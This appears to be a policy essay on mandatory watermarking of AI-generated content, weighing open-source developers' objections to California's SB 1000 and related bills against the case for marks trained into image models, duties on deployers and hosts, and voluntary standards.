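Image models may offer a better place to put a mark. In many of them, a generator produces a compressed version of the image and a decoder turns that into pixels. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained watermarks into each part.

The design of image models suggests that a decoder mark should survive many ordinary adaptations, because people who adapt a model to a new style or subject often train the generator and leave the decoder unchanged. Rebuffi and colleagues ran their main experiments on research models that generate images from a fixed set of ImageNet categories, and popular text-to-image models may behave differently.

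*LoRA-Key* (2026) puts the watermark in a LoRA add-on. Its detector still worked well on Realistic Vision, ChilloutMix and DreamShaper, three popular models that other people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Those models are older than the watermark, so the experiment presumably added the mark after they were fine-tuned. That is useful for someone who wants to mark an existing model, but it is weaker evidence that a mark in a developer's original weights would survive fine-tuning by other people.

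## Do EleutherAI and other open-source advocates think marking rules are workable?

EleutherAI has objected to AI laws that treat volunteers like large companies, but it has not said whether it would object to a marking duty. Several other advocates of open models accept marks on finished products but oppose duties on people who only publish or host models.

### EleutherAI's objection to the AI Act

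In July 2023 EleutherAI criticised the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act for not distinguishing between companies like OpenAI and Google, non-profit research groups, and hobbyists who fine-tune models. It supported the draft's emphasis on transparency and documentation but objected to the amount of work involved. Its main example was Pythia, a family of language models. To help researchers study how models learn, EleutherAI had released 154 copies of each model, saved at different stages of training. It argued that it would have to document, test and report on more than 5,000 copies and variants as if each were a commercial product. The draft also required energy data about computing clusters that EleutherAI did not own.

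EleutherAI set out its proposals in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint paper with Creative Commons, Hugging Face, GitHub, LAION and Open Future. The six organisations wanted baseline rules on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for all foundation models (large models that others build on) on the EU market. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass some threshold. The organisations also welcomed a passage that kept non-commercial systems with transparency obligations inside the law, because it reduced the risk of loopholes. But they wanted no duties for people who merely share components in public repositories. They argued that, as with open-source software, whoever builds a component into a product should make sure the product complies.

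Neither document mentions watermarking. The summary of EleutherAI's 2024 comments to NTIA in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* doesn't mention it either, but reports a warning that restrictions on open weights have major drawbacks and achieve little. In August 2024 EleutherAI also signed a letter about a California bill, published by Mozilla (2024), but the bill was SB 1047, which concerned the safety of the most powerful models. No public remarks on watermarking by Stella Biderman, who has led EleutherAI, have been found.

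Extending EleutherAI's 2023 objection to marking rules is therefore an inference, and the objection is weaker there. The final AI Act applies its marking duty to systems, so publishing thousands of Pythia checkpoints does not trigger it. California's duty covers images, video and audio, but Pythia produces text. The EU's abandoned proposal for marks in open weights would have been a much bigger problem for a project like Pythia, because training a watermark into the models would have changed what researchers wanted to study.

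### A duty on weights that anyone can change

The policy analyst Dean Ball made a similar complaint about AB 3211, a 2024 California bill that did concern marking. It would have required "maximally indelible" watermarks, meaning marks as hard to remove as the state of the art allowed. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, Ball argued that a determined user could still remove any mark and post the result as authentic. Platforms would then label it as authentic, so the law could help the people it was meant to stop. The bill also required a searchable online database of digital fingerprints for any "potentially deceptive" output. Ball thought this impossible for developers of open-weight models, who cannot see what other people generate with their models.

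An earlier, harsher version of the bill would have banned the distribution of open-source systems "capable of having their watermarking functions removed", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April 2024 analysis, *AB 3211*. Anyone with a program's source code can edit it, so the ban would have covered practically every open-source generator.

California's current law has a milder version of the same problem. In August 2026, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a post on the developer blog The Build, pointed out that the bill required a mark that was extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only to the extent technically feasible. Since users of an open model can delete the watermarking step, the post argued, either the feasibility clause excuses open models or publishing them in California is illegal. Morrison Foerster lists both requirements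 in the enacted law. It seems more likely that the clause excuses open models, since a legislature that meant to ban open image generators would presumably have said so, but a developer has to publish before any court decides.

Better watermarks trained into a model's weights would not fully solve this problem. California requires each mark to give the time of creation and a unique identifier, directly or through a link. A watermark in the weights is normally the same in everything the model produces, so it can identify the model but not when somebody made a particular picture. Only the software that runs the model can add that information, and the user controls that software.

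Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared controls on open models with the US export controls on encryption in the 1990s. He told NTIA in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the government investigated Phil Zimmermann for publishing the encryption program PGP and eventually dropped the case. The controls did not keep encryption from bad actors, but they did hinder law-abiding users and businesses. Castro was writing about restrictions on open models in general and did not mention watermarks. Later that year, the Center's parent organisation, ITIF, addressed them in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), which calls compulsory labelling, particularly by watermark, neither reasonable nor effective. The comparison with encryption is limited because export controls tried to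 keep the software away from people, whereas a marking duty can leave a model available and require a label.

The main reply is that an imperfect mark can still label a lot of content, because most people never change the default settings. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says a realistic goal is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content. The paper predicts that watermarks will work mainly for popular models and be of limited use where the stakes are high. Lilian Edwards, an honorary professor at Glasgow University, doubts that labelling duties are worthwhile but accepts part of this reply. In CREATe's *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026), Edwards expects ordinary people to go along with marks that companies add automatically, and unscrupulous people to evade them.

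Edwards was discussing hosted services such as Claude, and people will try to remove marks even from these closed models. The developer Guillaume Meyer disliked Anthropic's method, so he released a tool that he said could remove Claude's text watermark.

Whether an open model's output is marked by default depends on the software people use to run it. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), another submission to NTIA, says the company includes watermarking modules by default in its open model libraries. Hugging Face's Transformers library, by contrast, watermarks text only when an operator turns the feature on. The argument from defaults works for open models only if the most popular programs mark output by default, and a duty on model developers does not directly require that.

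### What a small developer would have to do

Ball objected that AB 3211 made no allowance for size, so a graduate student with a small model for predicting DNA sequences would have had the same duties as a trillion-dollar company. Applying the usual text watermarking method to DNA would also have been absurd, since it would have meant arbitrarily changing the genome of a new organism.

California's 2024 Act avoided both problems by leaving out text and systems below a user threshold, but SB 1000 has since removed the threshold. The Build argues that anyone who puts a fine-tuned version of the image model Stable Diffusion in a public repository now has the full set of duties. That depends on whether weights alone count as a "system", a question Ball raised earlier about AB 3211. But California's rule for hosts refers to the model weights "of" a generative AI system, so the reading is plausible.

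If it is right, the developer of a small image model has to do the following, going by Morrison Foerster's summary of the law:

- Put the hidden mark in images, video and audio, as far as is technically feasible. Under SB 1000 the mark must also show whether the system created the content or altered it.
- Offer a free tool that reads the marks from an uploaded file or a web address. A suitable tool from a third party is enough.
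- Collect users' feedback on the tool, use it to make improvements, and keep no more personal information than the law strictly requires.
- Tell licensees about their duties under the law, and act within 72 hours on learning that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies.

Some of these duties are easier to meet than they sound, but making the mark difficult to remove is hard. The developer can link to someone else's verification tool, which The Build calls the most important concession to small providers. A paragraph in the documentation might be enough to notify licensees, and the developer does not have to monitor them.

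Penalties under the Act are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The burden of compliance is uncertain because neither Ball nor The Build estimates its cost. In 2023 EleutherAI promised to publish every cost it incurred in complying with the EU's AI Act, and such accounts would help to settle the question. For now, the most convincing part of the argument concerns legal uncertainty. A company with a million users can pay a lawyer to decide whether its watermark is good enough, but a hobbyist publishing a fine-tuned model probably won't.

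Some free-software developers do not see the law as a threat. Kühn, who rejected the objections of GitHub and its partners to the licence clause, judged that "on balance, the law is a good one" and noted that GitHub had not named any AI system whose distribution the law would prevent. The Build's fine-tuned image model may be one such system. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), a template letter for open-source contributors to send to legislators, disputes the companies' account of open-source licences.

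The burden on hosts is easier to show. AB 3211 would have barred websites from offering any system that did not add the required watermarks, and Ball warned that Hugging Face might have to take down most of its generative models. AB 853's rule for hosts is very similar but adds the word "knowingly". The Build predicts that platforms will use automatic filters, block Californian users or require uploaders to attest that their models comply, rather than have lawyers assess each model.

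By February 2024, Stability AI had counted 78,493 modified versions of models from 18 popular families on Hugging Face. They included 2,036 versions of its own image model SDXL, from 1,417 developers. No host could examine all of these by hand. Attestation would require little work from the host, but it would shift the legal risk to the uploaders, many of whom are individuals.

The same submission also contains a good argument against exempting open models. Stability AI cited a 2023 estimate that models in the Stable Diffusion family produced up to 80% of all AI-generated images. The estimate is old, and the company had an interest in citing a high one. But if open models produce even a modest share of today's images, an exemption would leave a large gap in any marking scheme. EleutherAI and the other groups that wrote the 2023 joint paper had a similar worry about loopholes.

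### Putting the duty on whoever runs the system

Several companies would resolve this by regulating the finished product. Stability AI warned NTIA that broadly worded watermarking duties could cover researchers and developers who don't help build the app people use. It asked legislators to assign such duties "with precision" and praised a US Senate bill that distinguished developers from deployers. In the Open Source Initiative's collection, the software company Databricks recommends placing the obligations on deployers and focusing on high-risk uses and consumer products. Castro also wanted rules for specific high-risk uses and none for developing or sharing models.

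These companies use "deployer" to mean a business that builds a model into an app or service and offers it to others. The EU's AI Act usually calls that business a provider and gives it the marking duty, so the EU has largely adopted the division of labour that Stability AI asked for.

Mozilla, GitHub and Black Forest Labs made a related argument in their June 2026 letter with Hugging Face. GitHub praised the EU's Code of Practice for recognising "the distinct nature of the open source ecosystem", though by its account the coalition drew only on the Code's documentation provision.

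Putting the duty on deployers works well when the public uses a model through a business, but it does little about a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

The coalition and WITNESS had disagreed over whether developers should have to revoke the licences of people who remove marks, and the final version of SB 1000 partly meets both positions. According to Morrison Foerster, a developer who learns that an identifiable licensee has broken the marking can either terminate the licence or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system and making it available, and must report back. If the licensee does neither, the developer must report them to the state's attorney general.

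This largely meets the coalition's objection. A developer who sends a notice does not have to revoke the licence, and the statute requires the licensee to fix the system or stop, so the open-source licence can remain irrevocable. WITNESS did not get compulsory termination, but licensees who remove marks now face consequences. The process still cannot be used against people who download a model anonymously.

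Marks also disappear when nobody intends to remove them. Content Credentials include a cryptographic signature that matches a file's exact contents, so cropping or re-encoding an image breaks the match. WITNESS examined credentials circulating on major platforms and found that one of the most common ways provenance is lost is that the signature breaks and isn't replaced. It recommended that systems issue a new record, linked to the original, after each edit. This is a reason to put some responsibility on the makers of apps and editing tools, because the developer of the underlying model can't control what happens to a file later.

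### Voluntary marks and enforceable standards

Some opponents of broad duties use or recommend watermarks. Stability AI told NTIA in 2024 that it added imperceptible watermarks and provenance metadata to images made through its online service. It said platforms could use these signals, for example by reviewing photorealistic images from new or unverified accounts unless trusted metadata confirmed their origin. The absence of a mark would then also be informative, but the check would be practical only if most genuine photographs had metadata too.

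Context Fund wrote in its *NTIA Open Weights Response* that watermarking would make AI output easier to trace. It also discussed "per-use model tainting", which appears to mean marking individual copies of a model's weights to discourage people from sharing them. It thought this might be possible but did not recommend it "as a default or legal requirement". It did, however, want legislators to pass well-scoped mandates to make models and their output more transparent in large-scale deployments, which would cover a company serving millions of people but not a hobbyist.

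OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported a broader mandate, AB 3211, according to *California AI Watermarking Bill Garners OpenAI Support* (Waters, 2024). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued that new technology and standards could help people understand where online content comes from. OpenAI and Adobe mostly offer generative AI as a service, so they can mark output before it reaches the user. Their support is good evidence that a marking duty is workable for hosted services, but it provides little evidence about downloadable models.

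Voluntary marks also vary in quality, and a law could set a minimum standard and require checks that it is met. The April 2024 version of AB 3211 ambitiously attempted this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, outside experts would test a system annually by trying to remove its watermarks or add them falsely to genuine content. Independent auditors would examine reports on the risks of synthetic content, and a state department would choose the technical standards. The maximum penalty was the greater of $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue.

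Tests like these would reveal a weak watermark on a hosted service, and a regulator could then make the company improve it. They would be much less useful for a downloadable model, because its users can skip the watermarking step. A regulator could still check whether the official release marks its output by default and comes with a working detector. An open-source developer could realistically meet that standard, and it would cover users who keep the default settings.

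Ball also pointed out that AB 3211's standard would keep changing. If developers settled on one method and a better one appeared six months later, the law did not specify whether or when everybody had to switch. Large companies can adapt to such changes more easily than volunteers can. SB 1000 calls for marks that work with widely recognised industry standards. The Build argues that the only candidate in practice for images, video and audio is C2PA's Content Credentials, whose metadata disappears when somebody takes a screenshot.

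Visible labels are not an easy substitute. In *In Transparency We Trust* (2024), written for the Mozilla Foundation, Ramak Molavi Vasse'i and Gabriel Udoh rated labels and audible warnings poorly because they depend on people noticing and caring about them, and bad actors can easily avoid using them. SB 1000 no longer requires developers to offer users a visible label and relies on the hidden mark alone.
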